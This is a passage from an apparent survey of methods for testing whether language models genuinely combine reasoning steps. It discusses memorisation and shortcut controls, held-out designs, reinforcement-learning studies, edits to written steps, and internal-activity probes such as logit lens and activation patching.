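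Token limits had a large effect on some models. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 141 of the 354 problems at some level of help and ranked fifth of the six models. With 16,384 tokens, it solved 183 and ranked second. In a check of 50 problems, it had run out of tokens in more than half of its unaided attempts under the lower limit.

A small coding experiment suggests how the results might look with complete roadmaps. Qwen3-8B wrote programs for ten problems and passed the tests in 6.5% of attempts without help, 41% with a plan, and 89% with the plan and working helper functions. With the helper functions, it solved every problem at least once, so there was no composition gap. The researchers had already run a complete program for each problem to confirm that the helpers could be combined into a solution. Ten problems and one model are too few to be conclusive, but the result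 fits the view that missing steps caused many of the failures in mathematics.

### Controls for a low score

The easiest checks use replies that the researcher already has. Reading the replies to failed composite tasks by hand can reveal correct answers in an unexpected format, wrong reference answers and replies that stop partway through. The researcher should also check some of the answers marked correct, because otherwise corrections can only raise the score. The remaining controls need new runs.

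| Other cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Unreliable primitives | Test each part several times in different wordings, then repeat the test after selecting the composites |
| Longer or distracting text | Add the composite's extra text to the separate parts without adding any work |
| Unclear plan | List the steps in order, and compare with an irrelevant list of similar length |
| Untested step | Confirm that the answers to the parts are enough to reach the final answer, and test the last step alone |
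| Token limit | Report how many replies were cut off, and raise the limit until the score stops rising |
| Faulty grading | Review failures and a sample of successes by hand |
| Bad luck | Give the model fresh attempts at the composites it failed |

The most direct control is to give the model the correct intermediate results. If it then succeeds, there are two possible explanations for its original failure. The model may be unable to produce those results reliably, or it may produce them well when given each step alone but lose track of them in the composite task. Only the second is a problem with combining steps. To tell them apart, the researcher can compare the model's intermediate results in the composite task with its results on the same steps alone.

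If the model still fails when given the correct intermediate results, the last step should be tested separately. In the Roman numeral example, the researcher would tell the model that "banana" has three vowels and that twice three is six, then repeat the full question. In a separate conversation, the researcher would ask for 6 in Roman numerals. A model that reliably writes VI in the second conversation and keeps failing in the first can do the last step but doesn't use the results it was given.

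## Whether a high composite score can come from memory or shortcuts

Suppose a model doubles the number of vowels in "banana" and correctly answers 6. It could have reached that answer in at least four ways:

- It remembers the whole problem, because the question and its answer were in its training data.
- It remembers a template. It has practised many questions of the form "double the number of vowels in ..." and treats them as a single operation, which is no help if the question asks it to triple the number.
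- It remembers the steps and joins them. It knows by heart that "banana" has three vowels, and it doubles that number.
- It takes a shortcut, such as counting the letters.

Joining remembered steps counts as composing, as with Liška and colleagues' lookup tables. A designer has to change the question in different ways to separate the four routes to a high score.

| Test | Example | Rules out | Leaves open |
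|---|---|---|---|
| New input | the invented word "nalibo", which has three vowels | a remembered problem | a template, or counting the six letters |
| New pair of steps | tripling, if training never joined it to vowel counting | a remembered problem, and a template for this pair | a shortcut |
| Input that defeats the shortcut | "strength", which has one vowel and eight letters | counting the letters | a remembered problem or a template |

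A failure on "nalibo" is hard to interpret, because a model that combines remembered steps will fail too. The designer can check for this by asking for the vowel count alone.

### Familiar fragments in multiplication

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that language models solve composite tasks mainly by matching patterns from their training data. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. For each problem they drew a computation graph, a dependency graph that also records the value at every step. The graph for 7 × 49 includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34, which lead to the answer, 343.

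ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 59%. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it on solutions with every step written out gave the same result, as did training it for much longer, which cost $50,000 for the version without written steps.

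GPT-3 can't have memorized the answers to the new problems during this training. To find out how it produced its answers, the researchers looked at fragments of the computation graphs. A fragment is one value and everything that leads to it, such as the carried 6 and the 7 × 9 that produced it. Training on 7 × 29 would already include that fragment. The fragments in the model's correct solutions had appeared much more often in the training data than those in its wrong solutions.

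This is weaker evidence for pattern matching than it may seem. A model that joins separately learned steps would also do better on steps that appeared often in its training data. Part of the difference may also be built into the measure, because the paper's formal definition takes the fragments from the model's own solution, and a wrong step such as 7 × 9 = 62 can't match anything in correct training data. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could establish only correlations, because they had no access to the models' internal activity.

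The researchers have clearer evidence of shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can find the final 6 of 347 × 268 from 7 × 8 = 56. It can often predict the product's first digit from the first digits of the two numbers. The models learned such patterns, which helps explain why many of their wrong answers were partly right. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one wrong step. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised many of the products.

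The paper also argues mathematically that accuracy must collapse as problems grow. Suppose a model makes a new error at a step with probability e, and recovers from an earlier error with probability c. Its accuracy after many steps then approaches:

```
c / (c + e)
```

With a 1% error rate and a 0.1% recovery rate, the limit is about 9%. Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery is rare because it happens only by coincidence. If a model checks its work and repairs 10% of its errors at each step, the limit rises to 91%, so the argument is much weaker for such models. The argument also applies to any unreliable solver, whether or not it matches patterns.

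The multiplication scores come from 2023 models. GPT-5 can add up more than 2,000 looked-up numbers, as described earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to follow long procedures. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate correct text, whereas many later models also learn by reinforcement learning. Several experiments described below found that reinforcement learning helps models solve longer composites than they practised, which GPT-3 could not do.

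### Counting the combinations

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, asked a model for combinations of skills so rare that most could not have been in its training data, rather than looking for familiar fragments in its answers. Their test draws k skills at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor or red herring, and one of 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing or duelling. The model must write at most k − 1 sentences on the topic that together illustrate all k skills, so it cannot give each skill its own sentence.

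The number of ways to choose k skills from N grows quickly with k. After the researchers removed 17 common skills, 84 remained, which form 3,486 pairs but about 31 million sets of five. Combining each set of five with one of 100 topics gives about 3.1 billion possible tasks.

This number alone doesn't show that most combinations are new. The researchers estimated that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has up to 50 billion sentences, far more than 3.1 billion. The argument also depends on how rarely a sentence illustrates any of the skills. By their estimates, an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of sentences with a particular topic and five particular skills is:

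```
50 billion × 0.0022 × 0.0144^5 ≈ 0.07
```

The same calculation gives the third column below. The last column shows how often GPT-4 got full marks under the strictest grading, which also penalised naming a skill in the text.

| Skills to combine | Possible sets of skills | Expected appearances of each set with its topic | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,486 | 23,000 | 95% |
| 3 | 95,284 | 330 | 66% |
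| 4 | 1.9 million | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 31 million | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 406 million | 0.001 | 8% |

At most about 7% of five-skill combinations should have appeared in the training text. Even if GPT-4 had memorized all of them, that would explain only 7 points of its 12% score. Yu and colleagues conclude that more than a third of its correct answers used combinations absent from its training text. They found no similar evidence for any other model they tested.

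If combinations with five skills were a fifth more common than estimated, the researchers could no longer conclude that more than a third were new. They could easily be that common, because a book on rhetoric is likely to illustrate several of the skills together. The researchers checked only pairs of skills for independence. OpenAI also hasn't published GPT-4's training data, which may be larger than RedPajama.

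The sample may also be small. The researchers started with 100 combinations and seem to have kept only those without common skills. That would leave about 40 combinations of five skills, so GPT-4's 12% would represent about five successes, each the best of three attempts. The case that the combinations are new is stronger with six skills, because six-skill combinations would have to be about 50 times more common than estimated to overturn the conclusion. But that case probably rests on only two or three successes.

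The grading adds further doubt because GPT-4's score depended on which model graded it. GPT-4 graded its own texts, and the researchers checked samples by hand. Before the stricter rules, GPT-4 gave its own texts full marks on 36% of the five-skill tasks, while Llama 2 70B gave them full marks on 63%.

### From a new combination to composing

Even if a combination is certainly new, a model may not need to do both steps. Suppose its training data includes these three answers:

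| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Double the number of vowels in "banana" | 6 |
| Double the number of vowels in "tomato" | 6 |
| Add 7 to the number of vowels in "banana" | 10 |

If someone now asks it to add 7 to the number of vowels in "tomato", it can infer that "tomato" behaves like "banana" and answer 10 without counting vowels or adding.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching as substituting equivalent fragments of input for one another. Two fragments count as equivalent if they always lead to the same answer when the rest of the input is the same. A question is within the data's coverage if a chain of these substitutions connects it to a training question. Anyone who has the training data can therefore work out in advance which new combinations a model could solve by substitution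 alone.

To test the idea, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on chains of two arbitrary lookup tables with 50 symbols. Every new combination in the main test used table entries that the model had practised, but not together. The models learned a new combination faster and more reliably when the training data contained more evidence for the substitutions that combination required. On questions outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2%, the same as guessing.

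Some held-out combinations are therefore much easier than others. A designer who holds out combinations at random may mostly be testing well-supported substitutions.

However, learning which inputs are interchangeable seems to have given the GPT-2 models a representation of the intermediate result, so substitution isn't simply the opposite of composition. When the models succeeded, their internal activity was similar for inputs with the same intermediate result. But they couldn't handle table entries they had never seen, whereas someone who can count vowels can also count them in "nalibo".

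In SKILL-MIX, too, a new combination may require little interaction between the steps. A writer can often add a metaphor to one clause and a red herring to the next. GPT-4's score is evidence that it can fit several skills into a short text, but weaker evidence that it can use the result of one step in another.

### Training on single steps or whole tasks

Some developers now train models on composites, which makes a good composite score harder to interpret. A model may have learned to combine steps in general, or only to handle the kind of composite it was trained on. In September 2026, He and colleagues compared the two kinds of training, using the data-structure tasks mentioned earlier.

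For example, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed task, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on composed tasks. They trained both for the same number of steps and rewarded only a correct final answer. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. Length means the initial size of the data structure and, in composed tasks, usually also the number of operations.

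| Form of composite | After training on single operations | After training on composed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One operation repeated, such as a series of insertions | better at single operations, slightly better at composed tasks | better at both |
| Insertions and deletions mixed | little or no gain on composed tasks | clearly better at composed tasks, and about as good at single operations as the other copy |
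| Branches that split and merge | little gain on composed tasks, with accuracy soon falling to nearly zero as length grows | much better at composed tasks, though accuracy still falls sharply with length |

Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, showed the same pattern on mixed chains. The copy of Qwen3 trained on single operations stayed close to the original model no matter how often a chain switched between inserting and deleting.

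The branching task was to build a segment tree, which meant repeatedly splitting a list in half until each piece was a single number, summarizing each piece, and merging the summaries on the way back up. Every version of the model was nearly perfect at these individual operations, so the large gain on whole trees can't come from better performance on the primitives.

More practice could explain some of the gain on the chains. A composed problem with ten operations counts as one training example, just as a single-operation problem does, but it gives the model ten times as many operations to practise. The researchers matched the number of training steps but not the number of operations.

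He and colleagues also explain mathematically why skill at single steps may not carry over. Suppose a task is to insert the numbers 1 to 20 into an empty list, one after another, and a model gets every insertion right except the last, which it always gets wrong. Tested on the same 20 insertions separately, it scores 95%, so the product baseline for the chain is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. But it fails the chain every time, because every run includes the last insertion. The single-step average is even more misleading if the chain produces states that are rare in the single-step data, such as a list that has just had several deletions.

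The researchers changed the tasks in other ways to test how far the benefits of composed training extend. The trained model still did better than the original on search trees and graphs shaped differently from those in training, though it gained less on lopsided trees and graphs with few links. It improved only modestly on tasks that needed a new skill, such as building search trees for points in two dimensions, and training directly on those tasks helped much more.

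They also compared reinforcement learning with training on step-by-step solutions generated by a program. The model that imitated solutions did well on lengths it had practised and much worse on longer ones, as GPT-3 had in the multiplication experiments. The model trained with reinforcement learning declined less on longer ones. In a small test on requests that required software tools, training on requests that needed one call didn't transfer well to those that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked well for both. The test used 300 training examples of each kind.

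### New functions and deeper nesting

A language model's earlier training may have included inserting items into lists before a researcher trains it further. To avoid this overlap, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, `func_16` removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "aab" into "ab".

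The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model wrote solutions for single functions while it could see their definitions. The researchers then removed the definitions from the prompts and trained the model on its correct solutions, so it had to memorise what each function name meant. For the second stage, they split the functions into two groups and trained the model on functions from one group with reinforcement learning. They then tested it on composites of functions from the other group.

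| Practice in the second stage | One function | Two nested | Three nested | Four nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions only | about 90% | below 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Pairs, or pairs and single functions | not stated | not stated | about 30%, from 5% | about 15%, from 1% |

The test functions had never appeared together in training, so neither memory of whole problems nor a template for a particular pair can explain the improvement. The model must have learned something about nesting that it could apply to other functions, including at depths it had not been trained on.

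It was still far from reliable. Even a model that applies single functions correctly only 80% of the time should solve 51% of three-function composites and 41% of four-function ones. But part of the shortfall from these rates may come from harder inputs, since some functions make a string longer or fill it with unusual characters before the next function is applied.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the second stage, replacing reinforcement learning with training on the model's own correct solutions to the pairs. Scores on three functions rose by less than 1 point. They also report some transfer to Countdown, a number puzzle. After practising string composites, a model that already knew the puzzle's individual steps scored 35% on problems at the third level of difficulty.

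The pairs seem to have been a good starting point because the model could already solve some of them. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers, so it teaches a model very little if all its attempts fail. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that models trained directly on chains of four string functions stayed below 3%. Models that first learned from worked composites reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%. With functions that preserve string length, the scores after these two stages were 48% and 61%.

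*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for arithmetic but describes it as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. The two findings may be compatible, since Yuan and colleagues started with two functions and *Select and Improve* started with at least three parts. Both papers suggest that a model needs some early success at combining steps before reinforcement learning can extend it.

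A model may still have learned the relevant strategies in its original training, and reinforcement learning may only make it use them more often. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tests this with a small artificial language, for which the researchers know all the original training data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. It had therefore become much better at combining the basic steps, at least in this simple setting.

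### Gains on other benchmarks

Training on composites can also raise scores on ordinary benchmarks. Xiang and colleagues trained models on either their 300 primitive tasks or RACES composites of those tasks, using the same number of examples for each. They then tested the models on six benchmarks that they had not used to build the training tasks, covering coding, mathematics, logic, instruction following and long documents.

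| Model | Before training | After training on primitives | After training on composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

The four-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 after training on composites of only 50 primitive tasks, slightly higher than after training on all 300 primitives individually. The researchers conclude that models trained on composites learn reasoning habits that carry over to other problems. The scores are consistent with this, but a composite can contain up to 12 primitive tasks, so these models also got more practice per example. R1-Qwen-14B's largest gain was 4 points on following instructions, which may have little to do with passing results from one step to the next. Training on longer chains made little difference, with average scores between 50.7 and 51.2 for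 chains of two to six steps, and that variation could be chance.

Regmi, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *TimeThink*, separated composite tasks more carefully by how a model had practised them. Their questions are about series of measurements, for instance whether the first half has a higher average than the second. They trained their model, based on Qwen3-8B, first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning.

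| Kind of composite | After worked solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Included in both stages | 69.6% | 73.1% |
| Included only in reinforcement learning | 53.2% | 73.3% |
| Held out of both | 53.3% | 62.9% |

On a benchmark with only the second kind, the gain would appear to be 20 points, twice the gain on held-out composites. Regmi and colleagues also tested the model on the primitives to find out whether improvement there could explain the gains. Averaged over question types, scores rose by 18 points on the second kind and by 10 on its primitives. The researchers argue that improvement on the primitives could not produce a larger gain on the composites, so the model must have learned to combine the primitives.

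A higher composite score doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at combining the parts. If its accuracy on each of three independent parts rises from 70% to 80%, its expected composite score rises from 34% to 51% without any improvement in combining them. The model may well have learned to combine the parts better too, but showing this would require comparing its composite score with the product of its accuracies on the parts.

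### What to hold out

A test can hold out several things, and each supports a different claim.

| Held out | Example | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New primitive | the model has learned to triple numbers, but only as a separate task | it can use a separately learned step in a composite | it may rely on a template with a slot for any step |
| New pair | it has practised vowel counting and tripling in composites, but never together | it doesn't need a template for this pair | it may substitute familiar fragments |
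| New depth | it has practised two steps and gets four | it can continue a chain beyond the practised length | it may depend on a familiar kind of chain |
| New structure | it has practised chains and gets branches that merge | it can handle dependencies arranged in a new way | it may fail on structures that differ more |

Yuan and colleagues tested new primitives and new depth together, since none of the test functions had appeared in the practised composites. A new primitive here is one that the model has learned but never combined. If the model has never learned the primitive, as in the two-dimensional search trees, a failure may only show that it can't do that primitive.

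*OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models separately on each of two mathematical skills, and held out problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on problems that needed one of the skills, but in almost all cases they did badly on the held-out problems. He and colleagues similarly found that practice with single operations was not enough for problems that combined them.

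Tests on longer chains of problems than those used in training have produced more encouraging results. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems did better on chains of three than models trained on single problems. Accuracy was 69% rather than 40% for a model with four billion parameters, and 80% rather than 70% for one with 14 billion. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the way the problems were linked, which was the same for pairs and longer chains.

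Depth and structure can be hard to separate, because longer problems often have new shapes too. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies both in Countdown, where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) and 2 × (3 + 4 × 5) each use four numbers and three operations, but the first is evenly divided and the second has most of its calculation on the right. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers and with shapes they had not practised. They learned balanced shapes first and still had trouble with right-heavy ones, even when the depth was the same, a weakness that an average score over all shapes would have hidden.

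A designer can combine these tests by changing one thing at a time. If a model has practised two-step chains, the designer could test it first on new inputs, then on new pairs, then on longer chains of familiar pairs, and finally on branches. In each set, the inputs should make known shortcuts give wrong answers, and the designer should retest the primitives on the values that the composites produce. If the score drops only when branches appear, the new structure is probably the difficulty, and memory of the test questions can't explain a high score on the earlier sets.

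## What written steps and internal activity add

Two models can score the same on questions like "Double the number of vowels in 'banana'" even if one calculates its answers and the other remembers them. Besides changing the questions, researchers can look for this difference by examining the steps a model writes and its internal activity.

### Changing a written step

A model that writes 3 before it answers 6 has produced the right intermediate value, but its answer may not depend on that value. It could have reached 6 in another way and written the 3 only because solutions usually include such a step. A researcher can test this by changing the 3 to a 4, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue. If the model now answers 8, double the new value, its answer depends on the written value.

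An answer of 6 is harder to interpret. The model may have corrected the mistake, or it may have continued as if the 4 weren't there. The word "banana" is still in the prompt, so the model can count the vowels again and may ignore a wrong value even if it relied on the right one before.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this test on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took problems that a model had solved in at least three steps, changed one step, and counted how often the final answer became wrong. Changing a number in Gemma 2 9B's solutions made the final answer wrong 3.9% of the time on GSM8K problems and 64.5% of the time on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult test questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were about 12% and 78%.

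Jia and Mu conclude that models depend more on their written steps when a problem is hard for them. The size of the change made little difference, so the models weren't simply rejecting implausible numbers. But difficulty isn't the only factor, because Gemma's answer became wrong only 18.6% of the time when the researchers inserted a false statement into the arithmetic solutions instead of changing a number. A wrong answer also may not be the one the changed number implies, and harder problems leave more room for unrelated mistakes.

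A stricter test checks whether the model gives the specific answer that the changed value implies, such as the 8 in the vowel example. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 12 open models in *Breaking the Chain*. In one task, the model traces the variables in a short Python function and then gives the function's output. In another, it marks the items in a chemistry grading rubric as true or false and adds up their weights. The researchers edited the trace or rubric and asked for the result again.

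| Task | Model | Answer fits the model's own steps | Answer fits the edited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3-235B | 74% | 17% |
| Code | Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 47% |
| Grading | Qwen3-235B | 83% | 83% |
| Grading | Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 77% |

How much a model depends on its written steps can vary by task. Qwen3-235B followed an edited rubric as reliably as its own, but rarely followed an edited code trace. A likely reason is that it can work out the output directly from the function, but needs the rubric to calculate a grade.

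The low score on code could also mean that the model struggled to calculate the output from the edited trace. To check this, Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass their steps to a program that calculated the result. The drop after an edit then mostly shrank to less than 3 points. This doesn't settle the question, because the program both does the calculation for the model and stops it from reaching an answer in another way.

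Keeping only problems that the model originally solved, as Jia and Mu did, can also distort these tests. Pan and Pan (2026) measured this effect in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, with a related test that changed a value in the question instead of in the written steps. GLM-5.3 updated its answer correctly 7.4 points more often on the problems it had originally solved than on all 1,000 problems.

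Differences in difficulty can produce such a gap. Suppose a model solves all the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones, and responds correctly to a change on 90% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, it responds correctly on 70% of all problems but 75% of the problems it solved, because a larger share of those are easy.

### Intermediate results that a model doesn't write

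When a model answers without writing steps, researchers have to look for the intermediate result in its internal activity. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this in October 2025 with 18 two-step tasks, including the film and translation tasks described at the start. Other tasks included naming the capital of the country where a landmark stands, adding 10 to a number and doubling the result, and removing a word's last letter and reversing the rest. Each prompt contained ten inputs with their answers, followed by a new input.

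They first measured the compositionality gap as Press and colleagues define it. These are the results for four tasks with 100 questions each:

| Model | Composites failed, among those with both steps solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |

The reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, could reason for up to 2,000 tokens before answering. Writing out the intermediate result probably helped, although o4-mini and GPT-4o may differ in other ways. Some failures may have come from not recognising the task, since the prompts gave only examples. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing the gap. They didn't test the OpenAI models with these instructions.

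Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to study how models reached their correct answers. A language model processes text in layers, and after the last layer it converts its internal activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion after earlier layers. If the task is to give the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus", and "authentic" ranks near the top in a middle layer, the model seems to have found the opposite before translating it.

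The researchers scored each trace as 1 divided by its best rank, so a word that ranked first scored 1 and one that ranked tenth scored 0.1. In Llama 3 3B, the trace scored either at least 0.5 or below 0.1 on 82% of the questions, so it was usually either clear or almost absent. The pattern of traces could differ even between similar tasks, such as adding 10 and then doubling versus adding 100 and then doubling.

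The traces of intermediate results were only weakly related to accuracy. Differences in their strength accounted for about 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks, and clear traces accompanied many wrong answers. A model can evidently find the intermediate result and still answer incorrectly, or answer correctly without a detectable trace of it, so two models with equal scores may work differently.

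A trace could also be a by-product that plays no part in the answer. To test this, the researchers copied internal activity from one run of the model into another. For example, one run might ask for the opposite of "bogus" in Spanish and the other for the opposite of "excessive" in German. The researchers would take the activity from the point in the German run where the trace of "insufficient" is clearest and paste it over the activity in the Spanish run. If the model uses the intermediate result, the Spanish word for "insufficient" should become more likely.

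In the translation tasks, the original answer lost most of its standing among the model's predictions, and the Spanish word for the other opposite gained some. The German word gained about as much, so the copied activity must have contained more than the opposite. The effects were smaller in tasks about companies and their products.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for a predictor of which route a model takes. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. For some tasks, adding one fixed list to the representation of any input gives roughly the representation of its answer. Traces of the intermediate result were weaker in tasks that fitted this pattern better. In Llama 3 3B, the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in these traces across 12 tasks, and the relationship was about as strong in four other models. The researchers suggest that models learn to treat tasks that fit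 the pattern well as a single operation.

The relationship was weaker, at 30%, with another method of detecting the traces. A shift may also fit some tasks just because their answers are similar. For example, most directors' birth years are close together, so one shift could land near all of them even if the model had learned nothing special about films and directors.

### Questions that association can't answer

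A model might give the birth year of a film's director without first identifying the director, because the film and the year appeared together in its training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOCRATES, a benchmark built to exclude such associations. Its questions ask, for example, for the national anthem of the country where a particular university is located, or for the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a particular person was born.

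The researchers removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any document in a collection of about 4.8 billion. For each model, they also excluded questions it answered correctly without seeing the subject, since it could have guessed those. They then counted only questions for which the model knew both facts separately, and excluded replies that stated the intermediate fact.

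This left 7,232 questions before the checks on individual models. The researchers tested 41 models, and these are the results for GPT-4o:

| Questions | Written steps allowed | Correct, among those with both facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate fact is a country | no | 84.5% |
| Intermediate fact is a year | no | 5.7% |
| All | no | 7.6% |
| All | yes | 92.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with 82.6% for countries and 6.7% for years. The overall score without written steps therefore depends almost entirely on the mix of questions. In about 96% of them, the intermediate answer is a year. If the benchmark gave countries and years equal weight, GPT-4o would score about 45%. The score for countries comes from at most 166 questions, most of them about national anthems, so it is less general than it looks.

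Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because they often see facts about countries together during training. In a smaller model, Mistral 7B, traces of the intermediate fact also appeared more often when that fact was a country. GPT-4o can combine most of these facts, since it scores high when it writes out its steps, so its low score for years comes from difficulty combining them without writing the steps out.

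On a similar set of questions without these precautions, models scored about three times as high on average. The researchers also checked Press and colleagues' older set of questions about celebrities. In 85% of them, the subject and answer appeared together in a public collection of training text. A model may not have used these associations, but a correct answer to such a question is weak evidence that it combined two facts.

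The researchers could check one model, OLMo 7B, against its complete training data. They found 110 questions for which it learned both facts at some point and probably wasn't guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage of training, 12 of them after learning the separate facts. A model can therefore learn to combine facts silently during ordinary training, but this was rare in OLMo 7B.

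### Judging a condition and choosing an action

In the conditional "banana" example, the wrong answer 12 can come from misjudging the condition or from choosing the wrong branch. Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for these two steps inside Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, using the simple "dog" and "cat" rule described earlier. They copied activity between runs, as in the translation experiment, but chose prompts in which the condition and the answer point in different directions:

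| Prompt | Rule | Number | Greater than 5? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | if greater than 5, dog; otherwise cat | 8 | yes | dog |
| B | if greater than 5, dog; otherwise cat | 3 | no | cat |
| C | if greater than 5, cat; otherwise dog | 8 | yes | cat |
| D | if greater than 5, cat; otherwise dog | 3 | no | dog |

The researchers copied the activity at the last token of another prompt into the run on prompt A, one layer at a time. In layers 20 to 22 of Gemma 3 4B, activity from prompt D changed the answer from "dog" to "cat" at least 97% of the time, although "dog" is the right answer to both A and D. Activity from prompt C never changed the answer, although the right answer to C is "cat". These layers must therefore carry the yes-or-no result of the test, not the answer word. From layer 23 onwards, the model instead gave the answer word from the copied run.

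The separate signal for the condition appeared in all three models and all six languages, although one of the 18 model-language combinations narrowly missed the researchers' criterion. In Gemma 3 4B, it also appeared with other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel. Ni, Xiao and colleagues had earlier found components in Vicuna-33B whose activity represents "true" or "false" in puzzles about relations (*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, 2025).

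Thavarasa and Sukumar found no comparable signal for choosing the action. They searched for a pattern of activity that would switch the answer between "dog" and "cat", and found one that worked on every test prompt. The pattern was evidently tied to those words, because a general signal for "take the other branch" should also have switched "fox" and "owl", and this one did so at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma 3 4B, it still worked when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, as long as the answers were "dog" and "cat".

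A general signal for choosing a branch could still exist in a form or place that the researchers didn't search. Neither branch of their task requires any real work beyond outputting a word. In principle, the same method could show whether a model that answers 12 in the "banana" example had judged the condition correctly, but the researchers studied only prompts that the models answered correctly.

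### What internal evidence can miss

The absence of a trace is weak evidence that a model skipped a step. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, showed this using a digit that the model only had to carry forward from the question. Merin made ten versions of each question that differed only in that digit, so any difference in the model's activity at the end of the prompt had to come from it. A probe, a small program trained to read a value from internal activity, identified the digit from these differences 79% to 88% of the time on average in three of the four models.

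Researchers normally give a probe one version of a question at a time. Used this way, the probe was right only 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Training it on 45,000 questions raised its best result to only 52%. The logit lens works differently from a probe, but it could miss a film's director for similar reasons.

A value can also be easy to read in a place where the model doesn't use it. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country a given city is in. At the end of the prompt, the country was readable at least 92% of the time from layer 12 onwards. But replacing all the activity there with activity from a question about another country had no effect on the answer in any layer tested up to layer 20. The model did use the country at the city's name, where replacing only the part of the activity that represented the country changed the answer to the other country's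 capital in 79% of pairs.

The comparison of active neurons in AgentCoMa is weaker evidence than either of these tests, because it doesn't identify an intermediate value at all.

A model's internal activity can contain the right final answer before the model is able to use it. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this with short Python programs that have one-digit answers. The researchers used a probe to find the first layer where the right answer was readable. They also copied the activity from each layer into a prompt without the program, to test whether the remaining layers could produce the answer from it. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they could do so only 10.7 layers after the answer became readable, on average, a gap of more than a third of the network's depth.

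This method can separate failures that look alike in the scores. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of arithmetic steps from two to four, the share of programs for which the model reached and kept a usable right answer fell from 43% to 13%. In nearly half of the four-step programs, the model reached a usable right answer and then lost it in later layers. When they nested three function calls instead of using one, the share fell from 61% to 2.5%. With nested calls, the model most often failed because it neither reached a usable answer nor settled on a wrong one.

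Such tests require access to a model's internal activity, so most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The tasks are short, and many have one-word or one-digit answers. The tests mostly examine a single pass through the network, which produces one token. A reasoning model makes thousands of passes and can read earlier results from its own text. For such models, changing a written step may be more informative than searching for a hidden one.
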